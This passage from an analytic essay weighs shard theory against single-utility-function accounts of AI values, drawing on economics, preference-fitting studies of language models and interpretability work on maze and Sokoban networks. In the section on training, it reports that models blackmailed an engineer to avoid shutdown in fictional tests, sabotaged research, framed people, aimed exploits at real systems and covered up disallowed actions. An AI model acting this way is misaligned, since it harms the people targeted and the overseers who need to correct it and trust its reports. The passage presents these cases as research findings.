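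Yang and colleagues looked for an energy function for a whole transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer. One step in each layer, self-attention, replaces every vector with a weighted average of all of them. Yang and colleagues link a simple form of this step to the following energy:

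E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is the vector for word i, and ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ is the distance between two vectors. The first part of the energy is lower when the vectors are closer together, and the second part is lower when they are shorter.

Suppose there are two words, and each word's vector is a single number, 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The distance between them is 2, and exp(−½ × 2²) is about 0.135. The energy is therefore −(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.135) + ½ × (1 + 1), or about −1.27. Self-attention then replaces each word's number with a weighted average of about 88% its own number and 12% the other word's. The numbers become 0.76 and −0.76, and the energy falls to about −2.05.

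Each layer also has a feed-forward step, which transforms every vector separately. Yang and colleagues give this step its own energy and add it to the first one. Each step lowers its own energy but can raise the other's, so their proof that the total falls applies only while the vectors are far enough from the best solution. The proof also covers only networks in which certain tables of weights are symmetric. They tested 12-layer networks on two collections of texts labelled by sentiment. Averaged over 200 texts, the energy fell from layer to layer, both with random weights and after training.

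This is weaker than Pope's claim of identical behaviour, because these layers only move towards the minimum and the networks are simplified. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) restates the result, again only for symmetric weights. *YuriiFormer* (2026) describes the layers of GPT-style models as steps that lower two energies, one for the interactions between vectors and one for each vector alone, and uses this description to design modified transformers.

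A network can always be described exactly as minimising an energy function, but the description is trivial. If the network gives the output f(x) for the input x, we can define the energy of any possible output y as (y − f(x))², which is lowest when y = f(x). Like U(h, a), this function only restates the behaviour we started with.

The energy that Yang and colleagues found is more informative, since we can learn something from it about how the layers work, but we can't learn what the network is for. Their networks end with a separate step that uses the final vectors to classify the text. If we reversed this step, the network would classify favourable texts as unfavourable, but the vectors and their energy would not change.

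Pope expected defenders of expected utility to reply that a utility function is defined over the agent's model of the world, which an energy function isn't. He said that energy functions still made him sceptical, because they are mathematically very close to utility functions but have none of the connection to values that we would hope for. The reply seems right, though. Machine A's stored numbers are about diamonds and dog care, and the fact that some other function inside A is about something else is no reason to doubt them. Pope's argument does show that finding something a network minimises is not enough to find its goals.

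Pope made a similar argument about scores that a system computes for itself. Researchers trained a classifier on about 200 examples to recognise positive sentiment from a language model's internal state, and such a classifier can also push the model towards more positive text. Pope expects that searching for whatever scored highest would probably produce nonsense. He thinks our brains contain learned scores like this, and that we wouldn't want surgery that raised them by convincing us that everything was fine, just as the adult who likes juice wouldn't want the wire. But an expected utility maximiser that cared about the state of the world would also refuse the surgery, because it wouldn't improve the world. Both sides can therefore accept that an internal score can shape an agent's choices without being what the agent values.

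### Preferences as mental states or summaries of choice

Economists and philosophers were arguing about the same two readings long before shard theory. In 2008, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended "mindless economics", the view that an economic theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent. If this is true of all theories of choice, a set of context-dependent values is a redescription of a utility function whenever the two imply the same choices.

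Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study old pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were our only evidence about an agent, our theory could still be about the agent's mind. They also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices, since people can tell us why they chose something and we can measure their brain activity.

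Dietrich and List also argue that we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist, because our best theories of choice require them. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see directly, for the same reason. This argument supports the idea that something real lies behind choices, but it doesn't show whether that something is one utility function or many context-dependent values. For that we would need to know which theory of choice is best. Dietrich and List call it a "maximization dogma" to insist that every economic theory should describe people as maximising some function, and say we can find out only through research whether the best explanation takes that form.

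Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen that is close to the case of the polite guest and the cake. A dinner guest takes the medium-sized of three apples, but takes the small one if the large one is gone. We could say that the guest has complicated preferences over combinations of an apple and a situation, or that the guest likes bigger apples but follows a rule of politeness. Both explanations fit the two choices. Dietrich and List argue that one of them can still be correct, because the explanations attribute different thoughts to the guest and may lead to different predictions about other situations. For example, we might expect a guest who follows a rule of politeness to take the large apple when nobody is looking.

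Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by the role they play, so a preference is roughly whatever motivates an agent in the right way. They don't think we have to find it represented in the brain. When a cat comes to the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can say that it wants to eat and believes there is food there. If it then smells food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead. It would be far harder to adjust a description of its nerve cells to make the same prediction.

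This makes their view less demanding than the four conditions above. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that claims about such roles reduce to claims about how an agent is disposed to respond to what it encounters. If that's right, Machine C's preferences are as real as A's, because it responds to every offer in its table as A does. A defender of the mechanistic reading would have to say that how the agent produces its responses also matters.

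Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the right interpretation of utilities depends on our purpose. To describe how agents actually choose, we should treat utilities as psychologically real. To say how agents ought to choose, we need the view that utilities merely represent their preferences. On this division, we can use a coherence argument to criticise a person who pays three cents to get the same apple back, whether or not the person's brain represents utilities. But a prediction that training will give AI systems a utility function is a claim about how they will actually be, so on Okasha's view it should be read as a claim about something psychologically real.

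### Thoma's defence of the behavioural reading

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, disagrees with Okasha about the descriptive use of decision theory. She thinks we should treat preferences as summaries of choice even when we want to explain behaviour by what people want and believe. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice can cover all these cases, but only if it doesn't require them to share a psychology.

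Thoma's main argument starts with her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. To represent her choices with a consistent ranking, he would have to describe the outcomes in much more detail, including the taste, the caffeine, the meeting, how much milk is left and whether she is in a hurry. Thoma doubts that people have a separate attitude to each of these detailed combinations. She weighs a few simpler attitudes, such as liking coffee and wanting to stay calm, and we have no reason to suppose that this produces a detailed preference in her mind as well as a choice.

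This defence of utility functions concedes a lot to shard theorists. On Thoma's account, the utility function summarises what someone chooses, while simpler attitudes cause the choices. Pope and Turner similarly describe values as separate influences that together determine a plan. But Thoma's account doesn't require these attitudes to switch on and off. Someone who skips coffee before a meeting may like it just as much as usual but care more about staying calm. A shard theorist would still need to show that the person's liking for coffee sometimes has less influence because it is less active, and not because something else outweighs it.

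Thoma (2020) also accepts, in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, that a behavioural theory needs some psychology, since we have to take an agent's beliefs into account when we describe its options. If Machine A takes 4 pieces of glass that look like diamonds, we shouldn't conclude that it values glass, because it thought it was choosing diamonds.

A common objection is that preferences can't explain choices if they only summarise them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by unifying many facts, without naming a cause. The economist I. M. D. Little had made a similar suggestion in 1949, in a passage that Thoma quotes. He compared a record of someone's choices to a map of England, which is made only from the terrain and yet explains it. Such a record can help predict a person's next choice, but someone who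 wants to change that person's choices needs to know what causes them. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the behavioural view has lasted so long under such heavy criticism.

### Dennett's answer

Critics of shard theory can find a better defence than U(h, a) in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As Dietrich and List report, he argued in 1987 that we explain some organisms by their mental states rather than their complicated physical processes because that level of explanation suits our purpose. He called this the "intentional stance". On this approach, an agent's preferences can be a real pattern in what it does, even if no part of the agent explicitly represents them.

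Machine C shows why this is attractive. It has 100 entries and no stored value for anything. But we can predict all 100 choices from the short statement that it values diamonds and dog care equally and chooses dog care in a tie. Someone who knew only the first 20 entries could use that statement to predict the other 80 correctly. The pattern would exist even if nobody noticed it. U(h, a) doesn't pick out any pattern, because it has to copy out each entry.

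However, the pattern isn't enough to predict what faults, edits or further training will do. For that, we need to know that C works from a table. Suppose a fault changes the entry for 4 diamonds and 1 unit of dog care, so that C now chooses the dog care when it gets that offer, and every other choice stays the same. If we had thought of C as a machine with a diamond value, we would have expected the fault to change other choices too. We would make the same mistake if someone trained C by correcting one entry at a time.

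Dietrich and List make a similar point about doctors. A doctor operating on a brain haemorrhage may have to think of the patient as a physical system, though we would usually explain the same patient's shopping by what they want. Ngo takes a similar view of health points, which might help a doctor decide whom to treat first but wouldn't help anyone build a liver. Dennett and Ngo can therefore agree that a utility function may be the best way to predict what an agent will choose and still be a bad guide for the people who train or modify it.

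### What each side has to concede

Critics who rely on the behavioural reading can't draw conclusions about what is inside an agent. A function that fits an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent compares outcomes by their utility, that one edit could change its goals everywhere, or that it will behave the same way after more training. Such claims need evidence about its internal workings, which researchers have begun to look for in real networks. Dennett's approach lets critics say that a utility function is real when it predicts new choices, as they can for C but not for B, but they would still need that evidence to support claims about the agent's internal workings.

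Shard theorists have to accept that a system with several parts can still maximise one utility function. Machine A has a part for diamonds and a part for dog care, and we could call each a value, but it compares the two the same way in every situation. The absence of a single stored utility function doesn't refute the critic either, since C has none and its choices still follow one ranking. To show that context matters, shard theorists need to find parts whose influence changes with the situation, as B's rules do.

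Real agents may well combine features of A and B. Suppose a fourth machine stores a value of 1 per unit for both diamonds and dog care, but a photograph of a dog triples the value of dog care while it is in view. The machine sees the photograph at work but not at home, and in both places it can have either 4 diamonds or 2 units of dog care. It chooses dog care at work, where dog care scores 6 against 4, and diamonds at home, where diamonds score 4 against 2. If we cut the stored diamond value to 0.4, the diamonds score 1.6 and the machine chooses dog care in both places. If we restore that value and remove the photograph, it chooses diamonds in both.

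A shard theorist could say that this machine has a dog value that is more active near the photograph. A critic could say that it has a utility function in which the weight on dogs depends on the photograph. If they agree on the stored numbers, how the photograph affects them, and the result of every edit, they don't disagree about the machine. In that case the shard theorist's account is a redescription of the critic's, and the reverse is equally true.

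## How well one utility function fits the choices of language models

Most researchers have started from language models' choices, because nobody designs these models with stored utilities for diamonds and dogs that critics and shard theorists could look up to settle their dispute. The researchers write a list of outcomes, ask a model to choose between pairs of them, fit a utility function to some of the answers, and check whether it predicts the rest. U(h, a) doesn't help in this test, because each outcome must keep the same utility in every question.

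### Fitting a function to paired choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, then swapped the two outcomes and asked it ten more times.

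A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. To allow for this, they used a random utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies around an average. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability using the bell curve. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

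Suppose every σ² is 0.5, so that the square root is 1. If a model picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over $10 84% of the time, the gap in each pair is 1. The gap between the horse and the $10 must then be 2, so the model should pick the horse 98% of the time. If it usually picks the $10 instead, the function fits badly. The function has only 1,000 numbers to cover 124,750 pairs of outcomes, so its predictions about pairs it wasn't fitted to could easily be wrong.

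Mazeika and colleagues found that as models got larger, these predictions became steadily more accurate and circular preferences became rarer. A model choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes would have circular preferences a quarter of the time, while the largest models had them less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to work out the odds themselves.

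*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, the fitted functions predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices correctly, and the worst of the 28 predicted 88.9%.

These utility functions could have failed to fit the models' choices but didn't, which is good evidence that models don't answer such questions haphazardly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have genuine internal utilities, partly because they could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. The choices alone can't support that conclusion, since Machine C, which has only a table, also makes choices that fit a utility function. The models' choices are weak evidence against shard theory too, because nearly all the questions came in the same setting. The dog-and-diamond agent would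 seem to have one consistent ranking if we only questioned it at work.

Mazeika and colleagues did vary the setting in some ways. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the questions, changed the labels and inserted the questions into records of software work. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each model's utilities stayed strongly correlated across these variations. This rules out a ranking that depends on trivial details, but none of these changes gives a model much reason to value the outcomes differently.

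Averaging can also hide a dependence on context. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when offered $10,000, and the car in both orders when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model expresses indifference by answering A, and averaging over the two orders made the fitted functions more accurate. Averaging is reasonable when only the order of two options changes, but it would be a mistake when the context changes what the agent prefers. If we questioned the dog-and-diamond agent equally often at work and at home and pooled its answers, it would choose dogs half the time. The fitted function would represent it as indifferent, even though it has a clear preference in each place.

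One of their results fits a single ranking less well. They offered GPT-4o $1,000 immediately or a different sum some months later, and found that it discounted later money hyperbolically, so that a dollar due in n months is worth 1/(1 + kn) dollars today. Suppose k is 0.1. Then $1,080 next month is worth $982 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $1,000 is worth $455 today and the $1,080 is worth $470, so the agent prefers the larger sum. When the year is up, it will prefer the $1,000 again, like the person who regrets choosing the £105. The experiment did not test for this reversal, because every choice included an immediate payment.

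A ranking fitted to one-letter answers may also predict poorly what a model does in other formats. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and compared each answer with the utilities of all the possible answers. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did so 36.6% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle describes the result as a gap between utility and behaviour. Such a gap limits what the fitted function predicts, but it doesn't rule out that the model has another utility function that would predict its actions better.

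### Letting the model decline to choose

The most widely reported result in *Utility Engineering* was an estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues based it on comparisons between different numbers of lives in different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

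Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that a model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and that its preferences emerge only from many choices. On their reading, GPT-4o uses the neutral option to give the proper answer, like the dinner guest who leaves the large apple for someone else. Khan and colleagues think the models largely construct their answers to suit how the question is asked, so the forced choices reveal no hidden preference.

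The two answers conflict, though neither shows which reading is right. If GPT-4o were indifferent, its forced choices should split evenly once we average over the order of the options, and if it valued some lives ten times as much as others, "No preference" would be false. A single utility function over lives can fit either set of answers but not both. To fit both, we would have to include the answer scale in the outcome, and caring about lives gives no reason to care about the scale.

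Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, many of the shifts were larger than 0.114, which is how much the answers of people in different countries typically vary. In another experiment, models compared pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. When the models were asked for reasons before the rating, their preference between long-term and short-term attitudes shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking them to answer as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach also changed that preference, but did not significantly change their preference about hierarchy.

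Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in some narrower circumstances. Their results are evidence that one utility function does not fit choices across question formats, but they support shard theory only modestly. A shard theorist expects values to become active in situations that resemble those in which they formed, but it is hard to say which value should become active when a list of answers runs from 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 4.

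### The same choices inside different tasks

A fairer test for shard theory would change the situation in a way that could plausibly matter. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices in five contexts. Four were writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script), and the fifth was the bare question. The 50 outcomes were of the kind Mazeika and colleagues had used, covering human lives, animals, money, world events, AI gaining resources, and the model's own shutdown or replacement. Each model reasoned briefly before choosing and compared every pair ten times in each order in every context, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. The researchers then fitted a separate utility function for each context.

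The five rankings were broadly alike, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An outcome typically moved two or three places out of 50. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts by more than chance would explain. The exchange rates, which measure how much of one outcome a model would give up for another, changed more than the rankings did.

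| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest, for a typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

Part of the last column is noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing real has changed. The rank changes are more reliable because the tests allowed for chance. In a separate experiment on preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of changing the task with ordinary variation. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

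Some of the changes concern choices that people care about a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing for the video blog, and for none in the other three contexts. The bare question produced the second most unusual rankings, after Reddit, so it wasn't a neutral average of the other contexts. It resembles the setting Mazeika and colleagues used.

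This is close to Salant and Rubinstein's theory, in which an observable frame triggers a ranking. Trhlik and colleagues chose the frames in advance, and a death averted is the same outcome whether the model mentions it on Reddit or in an essay, so their result is evidence against the fit of one exact function over these outcomes. A single function would still do well on most pairs, because the contexts agree on obvious comparisons, such as ranking nuclear war below losing a dollar. It would do worst on close comparisons within a category, such as lives in two regions. To find out whether five functions are worth having, we could compare how well they predict new choices with how well a single function does, penalizing the five for their 200 extra average utilities.

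A critic can also question whether the task revealed the model's own preferences. A model writing a Reddit post may pick what a typical Reddit user would pick, just as a novelist with fixed values can write characters with different ones. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user wants. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the preferences a model displays belong to the character it is playing. If so, we could fit one utility function to each character, and there might be no further fact about what the model itself prefers.

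Models also differ in how much context affects them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offered 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models' preference for the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others barely changed. So we can't infer from one model's result how well a single function would fit another.

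Numerical judgements seem to be less consistent than simple choices. Some programs ask a language model how much a person would pay for an item, then estimate that person's utility function from the answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models with flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent differences between the models' answers and the best-fitting utility function. However, these answers reflect the models' beliefs about someone else's preferences, and a person with firm preferences of their own could be just as bad at guessing a stranger's.

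### Whether models repeat their mistakes

A different way to look for consistency is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if nearly all its error comes from scatter.

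Suppose two coding systems each attempt ten tasks many times, and both fail 10% of the time. The first always fails the same task and always passes the other nine. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails each task on one attempt in ten. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score on each task is 0.9. Its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Variance therefore makes up 0.09/0.10 of its error, so its error-incoherence is 90%.

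Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because longer attempts at the same question were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

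Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced incoherence, as expected, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

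This measure can rise even as a system becomes less erratic. On a single pass-or-fail test, a system that fails with probability p has a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. If training cuts its failures from 50% to 10%, its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. This makes comparisons between stronger and weaker models harder to interpret, but it can't explain the difference between short and long attempts, because their accuracy was similar.

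The measure also can't distinguish a single utility function from context-dependent values. The dog-and-diamond agent makes the same choice every day at work and the same choice every evening at home, so it has no variance, while an agent with one utility function and unsteady attention could have a lot. The variance Hägele and colleagues measured limits how well any fixed description, including a shard theorist's, can predict a single attempt. Some of that variance may even be a response to context, because they gave the model different worked examples each time on the science and general knowledge questions.

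They also offer a reason to doubt that models are optimisers at all. Systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time according to some rule. This argument bears on whether a utility function exists, but only if we choose the objective in advance. However, training doesn't pick systems at random, and a process that rewards success could find members of a very small class, such as systems that play good chess.

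### Values trained in one setting

All these experiments study values a model already has. Training experiments can show whether a new value stays tied to the situations in which it was taught, as shard theory predicts.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, a model working as an agent with access to a company's email blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this largely to the models' training in good conduct, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. They think that in the unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters from their original training text, which includes science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

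This example strongly supports shard theory, because the harm is the same whatever the AI is called. A single utility function defined only over such harms can't explain why the name matters, but one that also depends on who is acting could.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and averaged their rates of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

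| Further training | Amount of text, in millions of tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in situations like the tests | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more examples | 85 | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples and used about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the advice showed people facing dilemmas and the tests put the AI itself in one. It also produced the best results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on close copies of the tests could reduce misbehaviour on those tests without improving behaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the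 tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike them.

These results support shard theory only in part. A value with narrow triggers would produce good behaviour in the tests but not in the audits, and this pattern appeared. But if whether a value is active depends on how closely a situation resembles training, then training on refusing blackmail in near-copies of the test should have helped more than training on giving advice. Shard theorists can reply that "context" means mental context, and that giving advice and facing the test both involve thinking about ethics. That may be right, but they would need to say beforehand which thoughts will count.

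The training on advice is also some evidence that behaviour in several settings has a common cause. It doesn't show that the cause is a utility function, because a general habit of ethical reasoning could have the same effect.

Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with broader training. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

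OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar approach. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. Training on documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference in realistic conversations or agent tasks. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internal workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. The exploits and cover-ups could come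 from good values that are active only in a narrow range of situations, or from a single utility function that training got wrong, so they don't favour either description.

Earlier training can also determine how a value generalises to new situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if their documents differed. A utility function or a set of context-dependent values could therefore fit the examples perfectly without predicting how the two models would differ.

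## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can examine a trained neural network much more closely than they can examine a shopper or a dinner guest. They can read its activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works, and change them to see what happens. This helps them find out whether the network evaluates its options the same way everywhere, as Machine A does, or has separate influences that depend on the situation, as Machine B does.

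### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

Turner's group tried this on a network that guides a mouse through mazes (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). Another team had trained the network, rewarding it only when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When Turner's group put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ran past it towards the top-right corner. In some mazes it went to neither. The network sees the whole maze at once, so the cheese was never out of view.

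Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether the mouse is more attracted to cheese that looks close, even if the walk is just as long. According to shard theory, a value is most active in situations like those that formed it, and in training the mouse had usually been close to the cheese when turning towards it. An agent that only wanted to get its reward soon would care about the length of the walk, not how close the cheese looked.

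The team collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was fewer steps from the fork, closer to the fork in a straight line, or closer to the corner. A statistical model that used these three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

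Turner's prediction therefore came true, but it is the least secure of the three results. In replies to readers of a forum post of the same name (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the team mentioned a second set of 10,000 runs. In some analyses of that set, straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese didn't help to predict the choice. The team also got one prediction wrong. They expected the mouse to care less about cheese when the fork was far from the corner, because that was less like training, but their first analysis suggested the opposite. They later decided this result was probably a statistical artefact.

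They had also expected to find two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. At first they dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions, but they came to think the network's goals were more complicated.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly less attracted to cheese and otherwise behaved as before. By looking at more mazes, the team found eleven channels that tracked the cheese.

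To test these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. The replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but also some other information that affects the mouse's choices.

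Mini and colleagues then set just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, in channel 55, to a large positive number. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese was even more effective, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

The researchers could also weaken one influence and strengthen another. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting it while the mouse was running made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. A similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there. The two edits worked together without interfering with each other.

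This is why Mini and colleagues say the network has several context-dependent goals. Features of the maze predict which goal the mouse pursues, and the researchers can change its attraction to the cheese and to the corner separately.

However, these edits may have changed the network's beliefs about the maze rather than its values. A reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it could just encode where the cheese is. One reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a location that depends on where the cheese is, so changing the encoded location also changes the motivation.

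That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs. If we told the coffee drinker that the café had moved, she would walk somewhere else and want coffee as much as before. Subtracting the cheese vector may likewise have changed only the network's information about the cheese. It often made the mouse act exactly as if the maze had no cheese, and adding the vector had no effect, as we'd expect if the network was already detecting the cheese.

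### One utility function for the mouse

A defender of utility functions can explain much of the mouse's behaviour without supposing that its values change. Suppose it always values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 14, and each step it has to walk to reach either one reduces that value by a tenth. If the cheese is 3 steps away and the corner is 8, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3 and the corner is worth 14 × 0.9⁸ = 6.0, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If both are 8 steps away, the cheese is worth 4.3, so the mouse goes to the corner instead, even though its utility function is the same.

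This function fails in other mazes. The forum post shows one maze in which the mouse detours four squares to get cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't go two squares for cheese farther from the corner. The function also leaves out how close the cheese looks.

The defender could reply that the mouse values cheese more when it is near the corner, as the coffee drinker values coffee more when it is cold. Training gives the defender a reason to say this, because the cheese was always near the corner and nothing taught the network to value it as much elsewhere. The team's statistical model also helps the defender. It is a single formula with a fixed weight for each distance, and it predicted the mouse's choices in mazes that the researchers had not used to set the weights. We could treat its output as the difference in utility between going to the cheese and going to the corner.

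A shard theorist could use the same formula to describe how active the cheese value is. The maze study is good evidence that the network's goal isn't just to reach the cheese or just to reach the corner. But it isn't evidence for several values over one utility function that takes the maze's layout into account.

### Plans in a puzzle game

The maze network could have been following habits such as "go up and right" and "turn towards nearby cheese". Critics of shard theory often have in mind an agent that instead works out where its actions will lead and picks the best result. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that training by reward alone can produce this kind of planning.

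Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Looking ahead matters because one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody gave the network an explicit model of the game or a procedure for searching possible moves.

Bush and colleagues used linear probes to find the network's plans. A linear probe predicts something from a weighted sum of activations. For every square on the board, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Similar probes given the board itself did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed the answers and the probes only extracted them.

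When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles it began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans became more accurate if the researchers made the player wait five steps at the start.

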